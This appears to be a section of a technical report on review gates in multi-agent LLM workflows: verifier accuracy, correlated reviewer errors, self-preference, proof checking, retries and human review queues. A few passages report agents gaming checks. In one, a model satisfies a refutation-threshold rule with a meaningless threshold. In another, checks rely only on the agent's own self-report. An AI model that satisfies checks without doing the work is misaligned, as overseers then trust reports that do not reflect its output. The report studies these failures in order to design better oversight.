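On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier approved all 74 final programs, of which 53 (71.62%) were wrong and 21 (28.38%) were correct. It had sent back a few earlier programs, since the system averaged 1.07 plans per task. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the same model as the worker.

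The planner's checks were much stricter on this benchmark, but they did not separate correct programs from wrong ones very well. The percentages correspond to 31 accepted programs, 17 of them wrong, and 43 rejected programs, 16 of them correct. So 45% of accepted programs were correct, compared with 37% of rejected ones. Accuracy was still higher with the checks, perhaps because each rejection gave the worker an error message and another try.

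On Olympiads, 58.8% of the final answers were wrong, and the planner's checks had approved about 94% of those. Because the system redoes rejected work, that 94% leaves out errors that the checks caught and the worker then fixed, so the checks may catch more than 6% of all errors. Still, about 58% of the approved answers were wrong, which is a poor result for anyone relying on the checks.

These conversions are approximate. The generic verifier's false acceptances on HumanEval (13.51%) exceed the share of tasks the system got wrong (11.04%), so Xu and colleagues can't have taken all the error rates from the same runs as the accuracies.

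### Plausible figures and missing sources

In the financial workflow, Singh and Pawar also compared five models as reviewers of the extracted figures. This is the easiest point at which to catch a wrong number, but the reviewers had no access to the filings. They caught between 51.4% and 87.0% of the 346 planted errors:

| Reviewer | All errors | Dollar amounts | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
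| GPT-4o | 72.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

Wrong percentages were easier to catch than wrong dollar amounts, since adding several points to a profit margin often makes it look odd. Without the filing, a reviewer has no reason to treat Boeing costs of $63.1 billion and $71.2 billion differently, so it will reject correct amounts like these as often as wrong ones, as in the last row of the first table. A more capable model can't solve this with more reasoning, because the text doesn't contain the answer.

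A model can still catch a wrong figure if it conflicts with others in the text, as when gross profit no longer equals revenue minus costs, or if the model remembers the filing from its training. Either could help explain Qwen's high score on dollar amounts, but Qwen may also have flagged more figures overall, both right and wrong. Without false rejection rates for the five models, the scores don't show which would make the best gate.

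The paper describes the limit as structural and projects that even Qwen would catch only 60–65% of the errors in the edited reports. This estimate comes from applying the decline measured earlier, not from running Qwen on those reports. The limit does apply to a wrong figure that nothing else in the text contradicts, but these results don't show how many of the errors are of that kind.

### Does a different model help?

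A second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first. Qwen missed 45 of the planted errors and Gemini missed 95. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 12 of the same errors, but they both missed 30. Adding Gemini as a second reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 87.0% to 91.3%, compared with 96.4% if their misses were independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two reviewers both accept the same false claim:

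*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each reviewer accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each reviewer accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, this overlap is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. Halving each reviewer's error rate helps much more, reducing the overlap to 4.2% even at the higher correlation.

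Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims from five datasets, using simple classifiers, called probes, to infer each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. However, the rates at which both models accepted a false claim were close, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing an accurate reviewer seems to matter more than choosing one from a different family, at least when models judge fixed claims. Models may share more errors when one reviews work that the other wrote.

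A more accurate model isn't necessarily a more independent reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the analysis controlled for shared developers. The questions may partly explain this, since a strong model's few remaining errors could fall mostly on questions with a misleading option or a faulty answer key. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

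Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between LLMs and a separate class of judging models. One possible cause it lists is a convention missing from the scoring criteria. If the criteria for the financial report don't say whether costs include depreciation, every reviewer may make the same wrong guess, and the remedy is to rewrite the criteria.

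The strongest evidence for using a second model comes from reviews of longer documents. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. On average, a single review found 20% to 40% of the errors, depending on the reviewer. Omissions were particularly hard to notice. GPT-5.4 found 21% of them, compared with 58% of factual errors.

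Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. The scoring could also have favoured the mixed pair, because it compared keywords with an answer key in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English.

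### Fresh sessions and favouritism

Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review there. On a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session, 27.1% in a single review in the original session and 21.7% in a second review there, so a second review is better done in a fresh session. In the later study with GPT-5.4, Song found that Claude caught largely the same errors in fresh and original sessions.

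Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found that a model was too harsh on its own work, although many developers worry that it will be too lenient. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 competition mathematics problems, and three models reviewed the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite revised it once.

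| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Accepted first answers that were wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 48% | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 17% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 29% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 47% | 52% |

The same model reviewed its own answers harshly, and the set it accepted had the smallest share of errors, but only the improvement with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. A strict gate might rank the two reviewers differently, because in this experiment the revised answer was final and was not reviewed again. The experiment also counted unreadable reviews as approvals. These made up 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, so that model may be better at catching errors than the table suggests. Llama, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, approved nearly everything.

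Models' favouritism toward their own work is easiest to find when they grade free-form writing, where no program can determine which text is better. Even there it is hard to measure, because a strong model that prefers its own text may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not separating this bias from the judge's accuracy on the task. When a program can verify the answer, the bias may largely disappear. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less willing than a fresh model to accept a verified correction to their own draft, and found that this reluctance was weak or absent.

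Reviewing in a separate session of the same model adds little overhead but is unlikely to catch many more errors. A different model is worth trying if it is at least as capable as the worker. The best way to choose is to test each candidate on a sample of results known to be right or wrong, because who developed a model is a poor guide to how many errors it will catch.

### Programs that pass their own tests

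Program checks apply their rules consistently, but the rules may be incomplete. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, tested the program checks, or gates, in a catalogue of 69 small agent jobs, including work on legal documents, accounts and software. They introduced known errors into outputs that the gates had correctly accepted, then ran the gates again. This exposed 47 faults in gates that had already passed review and shipped. One gate, written to catch invented legal citations, checked only citations in the formats on its reference list, so it missed invented ones in other formats.

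After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged outputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the unchanged gates on a new kind of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. The gates, now covering 54 of the jobs, accepted 14 of 60 damaged files, or 23% (95% confidence interval 14% to 35%). They rejected none of 35 acceptable files.

Ten of the 14 false acceptances involved lists that had become empty. "Every dataset has a permitted licence" is true of a list with no datasets. Similarly, a check that every extracted figure matches Boeing's filing will pass if the worker submits no figures, unless the check also requires the expected figures to be present. Three more gates accepted legal documents that had all the right headings but no text beneath them. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already fixed that fault in another gate but had not looked for it in similar ones.

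The earlier score of zero was accurate, but it covered only the kinds of damage that the gates had been repaired to catch. Model-written checks had a milder version of this problem in Li, Yuksel and colleagues' *VeriEvolve* (2026), where Claude wrote checks and test cases for 30 file-management tasks. The checks agreed with the benchmark's verifier on all 141 test cases, but on only 113 of 122 new results from agents. They accepted 3 of 75 wrong results (4%) and rejected 6 of 47 correct ones (13%).

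Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a model reviewer to a program and requiring both to approve can't let more wrong results through, however bad the model is. But if the model mostly rejects correct work, a larger share of the accepted results can be wrong. In this section's first example, if a second reviewer caught no further errors but raised false rejections from 5% to 50%, that share would rise from 5% to 9%.

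### Proof checkers and what they leave to people

The strongest reviewers are proof checkers. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, has a small core program called the kernel that checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. Unlike human review, proof checking isn't affected by fatigue, time pressure or persuasive explanations.

With a reviewer this reliable, large teams of agents can produce proofs that no person could check line by line. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by dozens of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model later reproduced the proof. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model formalised the proof in 30 hours.

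Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a still larger project, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work also uncovered an issue that human reviewers had missed in a published argument for one of the theorems involved. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they avoided the issue by taking another route.

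Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, argues that a successful check in Lean is an important signal but that AI-generated code needs some tests first. The post discusses the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet run those tests systematically.

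A proof that passes in Lean may still rest on an unproved assumption, because Lean lets an author declare a claim as an axiom and build on it. Lean can list the axioms a theorem uses, which exposes these assumptions. The kernel may also have a bug, like the one in 2026 that affected Lean's soundness, its guarantee against accepting a proof of something false. Using a second, independently written checker reduces that risk.

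It is harder to check that a formal statement means what people intended than to check its proof. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a formula can look right and mean something else. A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but useless. Lean's kernel accepts both kinds of statement because their proofs are valid.

People therefore have to check that the final statement and every definition it relies on match the mathematics they had in mind. For the classification, those definitions include the groups of Lie type and the 26 sporadic groups. This takes expertise, but it is far less work than reading 43.1 million lines.

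## What happens after a rejection?

When a reviewer rejects a result, the tasks that depend on it stay blocked until something changes. The workflow can send the subtask back to the same worker, give it to another one, change the plan or ask a person. Suppose the reviewer of the financial report rejects the ratios:

| Response | What changes | What happens to the draft and the edit |
|---|---|---|
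| Retry with feedback | The same worker tries again with the reviewer's objections | They stay blocked, and the accepted figures stay accepted |
| Reassign | Another worker, such as a stronger model, gets the same subtask | The same as for a retry |
| Replan | The planner changes the subtasks or their dependencies | They may wait for different subtasks or disappear from the plan |
| Escalate | A person corrects the result, supplies missing information or ends the job | They wait for the person |

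Workflows often start with the responses that require the least work. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a scheduler proposed by Wei that first retries a limited number of times, then patches part of the plan, and replans everything only if that fails. In *SciDER* (2026), which describes a system for data-based research, a critic's verdict goes to a human expert for confirmation. If the system is running unattended, another agent checks the critic's claims against the project files.

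None of these responses makes sense if the fault is in the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues assign fault according to who was responsible for the file that caused the failure. If the worker submits an unreadable file, the check should reject it and the worker should try again. If the check's own reference data is unreadable, the worker can't fix it and the run should stop. Twenty-four checkers in their catalogue wrongly reported empty or malformed submissions as impossible to judge, so the run ended before the worker could correct them.

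Indirect evidence suggests that reassigning a rejected task to a model with a higher price per token can cost less than repeated retries. In the code-translation runs where software enforced the limits, Dhruv and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 used much of its budget on retries because its commands failed more often than those of the other models. It finished three files per run at about $2 each. Claude Opus 5 costs more per token but finished 12 to 15 files per run at about $1 each. The evidence is indirect because nobody passed a rejected file from one model to the other.

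### How much does another attempt help?

In VeriMAP, where a planning model writes each subtask's checks, a worker gets up to three attempts at a subtask. If they all fail, the planner receives the old plan, along with a record of the failed subtask and the work leading up to it. It then writes a new plan and execution restarts from the beginning, so even accepted subtasks may be redone. The system allows five plans in total.

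Xu and colleagues compared this with a single pass through the first plan:

| Benchmark | Generic verifier, single pass | Generic verifier, with replanning | Planner's checks, single pass | Planner's checks, with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 73.2% | 77.6% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval | 86.5% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 28.38% | 28.38% | 31.08% | 40.54% |
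| GSM8K | 82.0% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads | 23.6% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 41.2% |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, replanning solved about seven more of the 74 problems when it used the planner's checks, but no more when it used the generic verifier. Xu and colleagues conclude that specific checks give the planner more informative signals.

A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that the generic verifier rarely rejected anything. Tasks on this benchmark averaged 1.07 plans with the generic verifier and 1.85 with the planner's checks. On Olympiads, where the generic verifier rejected more, it gained 5.4 points from 0.46 extra plans per task. The planner's checks gained 9.2 points from 0.84 extra plans, about the same gain per plan. These results are therefore better evidence that catching more errors helps than that writing better feedback does.

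They also don't isolate replanning. According to the paper's appendix, the single-pass runs also had no retries and passed failed results on to dependent tasks. If a rejection changed nothing in these runs, adding a generic verifier should have made no difference. Yet on GSM8K the single-pass version scored 82.0%, compared with 57.2% for the version without review, so either the appendix's description is wrong or the two versions differed in some other way.

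### Feedback the worker can use

Specific feedback should still help, because a worker that retries usually has the same instructions and inputs as before. If the reviewer says only that "the figures look unreliable", the extraction agent can't tell which one to change, so it may resubmit the same figures or make a correct one wrong. The agent has a specific error to fix when the reviewer points out that the cost is $71.2 billion in the submission but $63.1 billion in the filing.

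VeriMAP's program checks return the failed test and the full error trace, while its verifier model returns an explanation of what was wrong and how to correct it. The critic in *SciDER* produces a separate repair instruction for each aspect it reviews, so agents can revise the affected part without rerunning everything. Reporting all known faults together also avoids a separate attempt and review for each one.

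A worker can also learn from specific feedback how to satisfy the check without improving the work. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by a team at IdeaHorizon, describes a research system that once required every hypothesis to have a numerical threshold for refuting it. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the model met the requirement with a meaningless threshold, saying that a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it.

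Nor does a good correction help if later agents fail to carry it forward, as sometimes happened in the financial workflow.

### A check that mostly ended runs

The same IdeaHorizon system provides the strongest evidence against automatic pass-or-fail checks between agents. An earlier version ran such checks after each agent's work to decide whether the run could continue. In 324 transcripts, the team found 87 sequences in which an agent failed a particular check. The agent later corrected the problem in 11 of them (13%) and never passed the check in the other 76.

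The writing agent ran 17 times under this system and never completed its work. In one project, the software, not a reviewer, blocked 23 attempts to restart an agent, each time because a check had failed four times in a row.

The team removed the layer, and *Research-Native by Construction* gives several reasons. Some checks relied on a report written by the agent's own tool, so they tested only whether the agent had given itself a pass. Others used a count where judgement was needed. One required at least five cited claims, so an agent could pass by scattering five references through the text, while a focused paper with three sound references would fail. Other checks tested whether someone had authorised a dangerous command, but they ran after the command had, when ending the run could no longer undo it.

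The checks still run, but their findings now go to a reviewer. Strict requirements apply earlier, when an agent tries to save or finalise a document. If the document fails, the tool blocks it and lists every failed requirement while the agent can still make changes. Other checks run inside the tools or as the agent finishes.

In the new system, an experiment still can't start without a finalised plan, and nobody can finalise a paper until the reviewer accepts it. The team's experience is therefore a stronger argument against letting crude checks end a run than against keeping dependent tasks blocked.

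The numbers come from one company's own projects, under a configuration it has since abandoned. The team reports no comparable count for the replacement, so we can't tell whether agents now correct more of their errors. It also doesn't say how many of the 76 failures involved bad work. Some of those runs may have been hopeless, and stopping them would then have been right. If a few faulty checks caused most of the failures, the 87 sequences are much weaker evidence than they seem.

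### Retrying or going back

Sometimes the worker whose result was rejected did nothing wrong. If the reviewer mistakenly accepted a cost of $71.2 billion, the ratio agent will get a wrong ratio however many times it retries. The supervisor has to withdraw the acceptance of the figures, have them redone, and again block every task that depends on them.

Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested when it is worth letting a workflow return to earlier subtasks. One workflow could only move forward through its subtasks, and another could also repeat the current one. Two more could return to any subtask, one using a plan written for the specific task and the other using a general plan for the whole benchmark. All four workflows and a single agent, included for comparison, ran on GPT-4o-mini.

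TextCraft tasks involve making an item from a chain of recipes, and the number gives the length of the chain. ALFWorld is a simulated household where the agent has to find and use objects. Finance-Agent asks questions that require research in company filings. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Forward only | Local retry | Return anywhere, specific plan | Return anywhere, general plan |
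|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-2 | 94.3% | 58.6% | 88.0% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| TextCraft-3 | 82.5% | 17.9% | 61.0% | 50.4% | 71.5% |
| TextCraft-4 | 45.5% | 0.0% | 36.4% | 15.2% | 36.4% |
| ALFWorld | 33.8% | 52.2% | 44.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% |
| Finance-Agent | 12.4% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 15.2% |

Local retry helped a lot in TextCraft, where the order of the steps is mostly known and the agent can easily see what it has made. Being able to go further back helped only with the general plan, and not on the longest chains. A single agent did better than every divided workflow.

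Returning to an earlier subtask helped most in ALFWorld, where an agent often learns from a later step that it searched the wrong place. Local retry did worse there than no retry, possibly because agents repeated a hopeless step until they used up the 75 tool calls allowed per task. On Finance-Agent, the differences between workflows were too small to rank them with only 35 test questions. Going back doesn't help much if the agent still can't find the right document.

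Letting a workflow return to earlier subtasks can use many more tokens. On ALFWorld tasks that both solved, the workflow with a specific plan used about 177,000 tokens per task, compared with 45,000 for the single agent. Success also depends on choosing the right subtask to return to. In a further test, where the planner also saw summaries of successful runs, the general-plan workflow solved 69.5% of TextCraft-3 tasks. Upgrading only the agent that chose the next subtask to GPT-5-mini raised this to 91.1%. Upgrading only the workers raised it to 95.5%, which also gives some support for reassigning difficult subtasks to a stronger model.

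In these workflows, the agent that chose the next subtask also judged how the work was going, and no separate reviewer accepted or rejected results. The study is therefore evidence about where to send work once someone has noticed a problem.

### Making sure the work stops

A workflow with unlimited retries may never finish, so it needs limits enforced in code. A cap on review rounds alone is not enough. It would not have stopped the 67-call case from Dhruv and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom also cite, because the writing agent made all its calls in a single pass, before the reviewer's turn.

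CodeScribe, which enforces the call limit in code, also caps rounds at five by default. When it refuses a command, it returns an error message so the agent can try something else. After several failures in a row, it tells the agent to report a blocker instead of continuing.

Limits on individual subtasks are not enough if a failure can send work back to an earlier subtask. The earlier subtask and everything that depends on it then run again, each with a fresh set of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the run still stops if there is also a limit, *R*, on how many times this can happen in the whole run. If subtask *v* is allowed *m*ᵥ attempts, the total number of attempts is at most

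(*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ

With three attempts per subtask and two returns allowed, the five-subtask version of the financial report can take at most 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. A developer can calculate this maximum before the run starts. The actual number will usually be lower because branches that don't depend on the repeated subtask keep their accepted results.

The limit on returns must never reset during the run. If each subtask had its own allowance that reset whenever it ran again, the ratio task could keep sending the figures back forever. A crash can cause the same problem if the count is kept only in memory. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore counts returns from the saved log. When they removed this safeguard in a test, the run never ended.

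A workflow can also stop early when attempts no longer change anything. In tests with a limit of ten attempts and a rule to stop after three without progress, a worker that was stuck from the start made only three attempts. The worker was a simple program with a known repair rate, so these tests confirm that the rule works but don't measure how often it would help real agents.

IdeaHorizon applies a similar idea to agents that report being blocked. It restarts them only after their instructions or other agents' output has changed. The system ignores the blocked agent's own output, because otherwise each new report of being blocked would count as a change. When it refuses to restart an agent, it lists the available options, which include asking a person. Before the software handled such decisions, a supervising model once used 47 turns and 6.7 million tokens waiting while it considered whether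 an agent should continue.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the attempts run out. In *AgentX* (2026), which describes agents that improve recommender systems, the coding agent gets up to three attempts to fix code that fails verification. If they all fail, the round ends and the code goes no further. Im's version with correction but no blocking instead let the rejected change through after the last attempt. A gate with that rule delays errors the worker can't fix but doesn't stop them.

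The proof doesn't cover time spent waiting for a person, who may never answer. It also guarantees only that the agents stop, not that they achieve anything. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' loops used up all its attempts on every run because the agent program returned empty output. The limit worked as intended, but the log didn't record the cause, so a person taking over would have known only that the attempts had failed.

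## How much does waiting for approval slow the work?

An approval gate delays dependent tasks by the time a submission waits for a reviewer plus the time the review takes. An automated reviewer can usually start at once, so most of the delay is the review itself. With human reviewers, the wait can be much longer than the review.

### Review time on the longest chain

Only the reviews on the longest chain of dependent tasks delay the final result. In the five-subtask version of the financial report, workers produce the ratios and the charts in parallel, so the longest chain has four subtasks. If each review takes ten minutes and starts immediately, the five reviews use 50 minutes of reviewers' time but delay the report by 40. If there were only one reviewer and the ratios and charts arrived together, one would wait while the other was reviewed, and the delay would be 50 minutes.

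Checks done by a program usually add little delay. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Sherlock* that simple programs for comparing two answers ran in under 0.05 seconds, while one model call took two to three seconds on average.

Review by a model can take many model calls. Ro and colleagues measured several ways of verifying the output of a small worker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In some, the same model or a larger one criticised the worker's answer, which could then be revised. In others, the software took a majority vote over several answers, or had two models debate before a third judged them. At worst, a single verifier raised latency (the time to get a result) to 28.9 times that of the unverified answer on instruction-following tasks, and cost to 53.2 times on programming tasks.

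A subtask that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly five minutes at 28.9 times the latency, and six such subtasks run in sequence would take 29 minutes instead of one.

These figures are maximums, and they are inflated by the small size of the worker. Criticism from a model almost nine times larger adds a lot of overhead relative to the worker's first answer. A few minutes of review matter much less if the worker spends an hour on a subtask. More overhead didn't reliably improve accuracy, and in some cases extra verification made the answers worse.

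### The queue for a human reviewer

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, to teams that check AI output. For a single reviewer, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average review time

- *ρ* is utilization, the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming reviews take up. The factor *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) equals 1 at 50% utilization, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%, so extra work causes much more delay when the reviewer is already busy.
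- *c* measures how much review times vary. It is their standard deviation divided by their average. If every review takes the same time, *c*² is 0. If the times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, *c*² is 1.
- The average review time affects the wait twice, because longer reviews also raise utilization.

The formula assumes that submissions arrive at random and that the reviewer can keep up on average.

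Suppose one reviewer serves several workflows that together produce four subtasks an hour. In the earlier example of a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, 80 of every 100 submissions pass, so each subtask needs 1.25 submissions on average and the reviewer receives five submissions an hour. Reviews average ten minutes, so they fill 50 minutes of every hour, which is 83% utilization. With exponential review times, the average submission waits 5 × 1 × 10 = 50 minutes before its review starts, even though the reviewer is free for a sixth of the time.

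The table shows how the wait changes with the workload, and how much time the reviews add to a chain of six gates:

| Subtasks per hour | Utilization | Average wait per submission | Time added to a chain of six gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 7 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 3 | 63% | 17 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 4 | 83% | 50 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| 4.5 | 94% | 150 minutes | 20 hours |
| 4.8 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

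The last column counts 1.25 submissions per gate, each with its wait and ten-minute review, but excludes the time workers spend on rework. At four subtasks an hour, reviews take 75 minutes of this chain's 7.5 hours, and the other 6.25 hours are spent in the queue. At 4.8 subtasks an hour, reviews require all of the reviewer's time. The queue then keeps growing because the reviewer can't make up any time spent without work.

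These are working hours, so twenty hours is two and a half working days. A submission that arrives in the evening also waits until morning.

More variable review times lengthen the wait even when the average review time stays the same. At 83% utilization, the 50-minute wait would fall to 25 minutes if every review took exactly ten minutes. It would rise to 81 minutes if nine reviews in ten took five minutes and the tenth took 55. Bursts of submissions also lengthen the wait, and agents working in parallel could easily cause them by finishing at about the same time. Bartolucci and Vivo approximate the effect of bursts by replacing the 1 in (1 + *c*²) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 3, the 50-minute wait doubles.

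Gates also limit the queue somewhat, an effect the formula leaves out. A chain can't submit anything else while its latest result is awaiting review, so a reviewer who serves only one chain never has more than one submission waiting. The queue can grow without limit only if new jobs keep starting while earlier ones are waiting for review.

### Why busy reviewers check less

The formula treats the average review time as fixed, but a reviewer with a long queue can shorten it by checking less carefully. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational choice. In their model, the reviewer first glances at an output and estimates the chance *π* that it contains an error. A closer check is worthwhile only if

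*π* > *θ*/(*κK*)

Here *K* is the loss if an error gets through, *κ* measures how quickly checking finds errors, and *θ* is the value of the reviewer's time, counting the delay to everything else in the queue. Checking initially reduces the expected loss at a rate of *κKπ*. If this is less than *θ*, the reviewer's time is better spent on other submissions. A longer queue raises *θ*, so an output has to look riskier before the reviewer checks it.

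In the model, the reviewer checks an output until its remaining chance of error falls to a threshold, then approves it. In one numerical example, risky outputs become more common and the busier reviewer's threshold rises from 11% to 33%. According to the model's formula for review time, an output with a 40% chance of error would get about 40 minutes of checking before the change and six minutes after it.

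Whether this is a good decision depends on *K*, which in a gated workflow should include the dependent work that a false acceptance would spoil. If the value of reviewer time stays fixed, doubling *K* halves the threshold. A reviewer can see the queue but often can't see the damage to later tasks, so the threshold may well be too high in practice.

Hurried reviews can also fail to save time. Suppose a reviewer cuts each review from ten minutes to five, so one more submission in ten gets through with an error that the same team later spends an hour repairing. The average time per submission is then 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 minutes, one minute more than before.

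Occasional long repairs can lengthen the queue even when the average time per task falls. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks done by hand, which take an hour each, with AI drafts that take half an hour to review. About 15% of the drafts come back later and need more than two further hours, which brings the average to 51 minutes. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes for the manual work and 42 minutes for the AI drafts. The drafts shorten waits only when the team is busy enough for the saving in average time to outweigh the extra variation in task time.

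These results come from a model, not from observing reviewers. Patent offices provide some evidence that less time leads to weaker review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a proposal for limiting how much material reaches human reviewers, cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

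This fits the model's prediction, although the patent office cut the examiners' time, while reviewers in the model choose to spend less. Promotion may also have changed other parts of the examiners' work, such as how much supervision they had.

A team that measures only waiting time could therefore miss much of the harm from overloading reviewers. If reviewers under pressure catch 50% of errors instead of 80%, waits may stay short, but the share of five-subtask chains that are fully correct falls from 77% to 54% in the earlier calculation.

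### Slower reviews at some firms, lighter reviews at another

Most of the field data comes from software teams, because code-hosting sites record when each pull request is opened and approved.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a Harvard working paper, used the fact that firms adopted AI coding tools at different times to estimate the tools' effects. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Woodruff reports these changes after firms adopted coding agents:

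| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed work items | +13.7% (borderline significance) |

Reviewers at these firms seem to have become slower and more thorough. The August version also found that a larger share of code updates needed revision, which adds to reviewers' work as the 1.25 submissions do in the example. Firms responded by moving effort from coding, which fell by an estimated 22.7%, to review, which rose by 43.4%. Without that shift, the waits would probably have grown even more.

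Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that review still worked under a heavy load, but adds that the paper has no data on outages and that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that human bottlenecks absorbed much of the gain from AI coding tools before release.

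*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, pull request volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Review time rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, even though the pull requests became considerably larger.

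This is close to what Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts for an overloaded team. The 655 firms mostly handled the extra code with longer waits and more review labour, while this company merged more of it with less human scrutiny. The company's goal rewarded merged pull requests, which may have encouraged this. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but developers reverse a change only if they notice the problem and choose to undo it.

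Some of the decline in scrutiny may have nothing to do with agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in the 103 software projects that adopted agents, but also in projects without them. He et al. had no comparison group for the company-wide review trends.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in public projects, the median agent-written pull request took less time to merge than the median human-written one in every month studied, from about May 2025. Agents could still slow down review overall, because both kinds of pull request compete for the same reviewers. The figures exclude unmerged pull requests.

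*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of those surveyed, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Reviews had become slower since the adoption of AI according to 38%, and faster according to 25%. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers see review as a bottleneck, so the Harvard data is better evidence of a slowdown.

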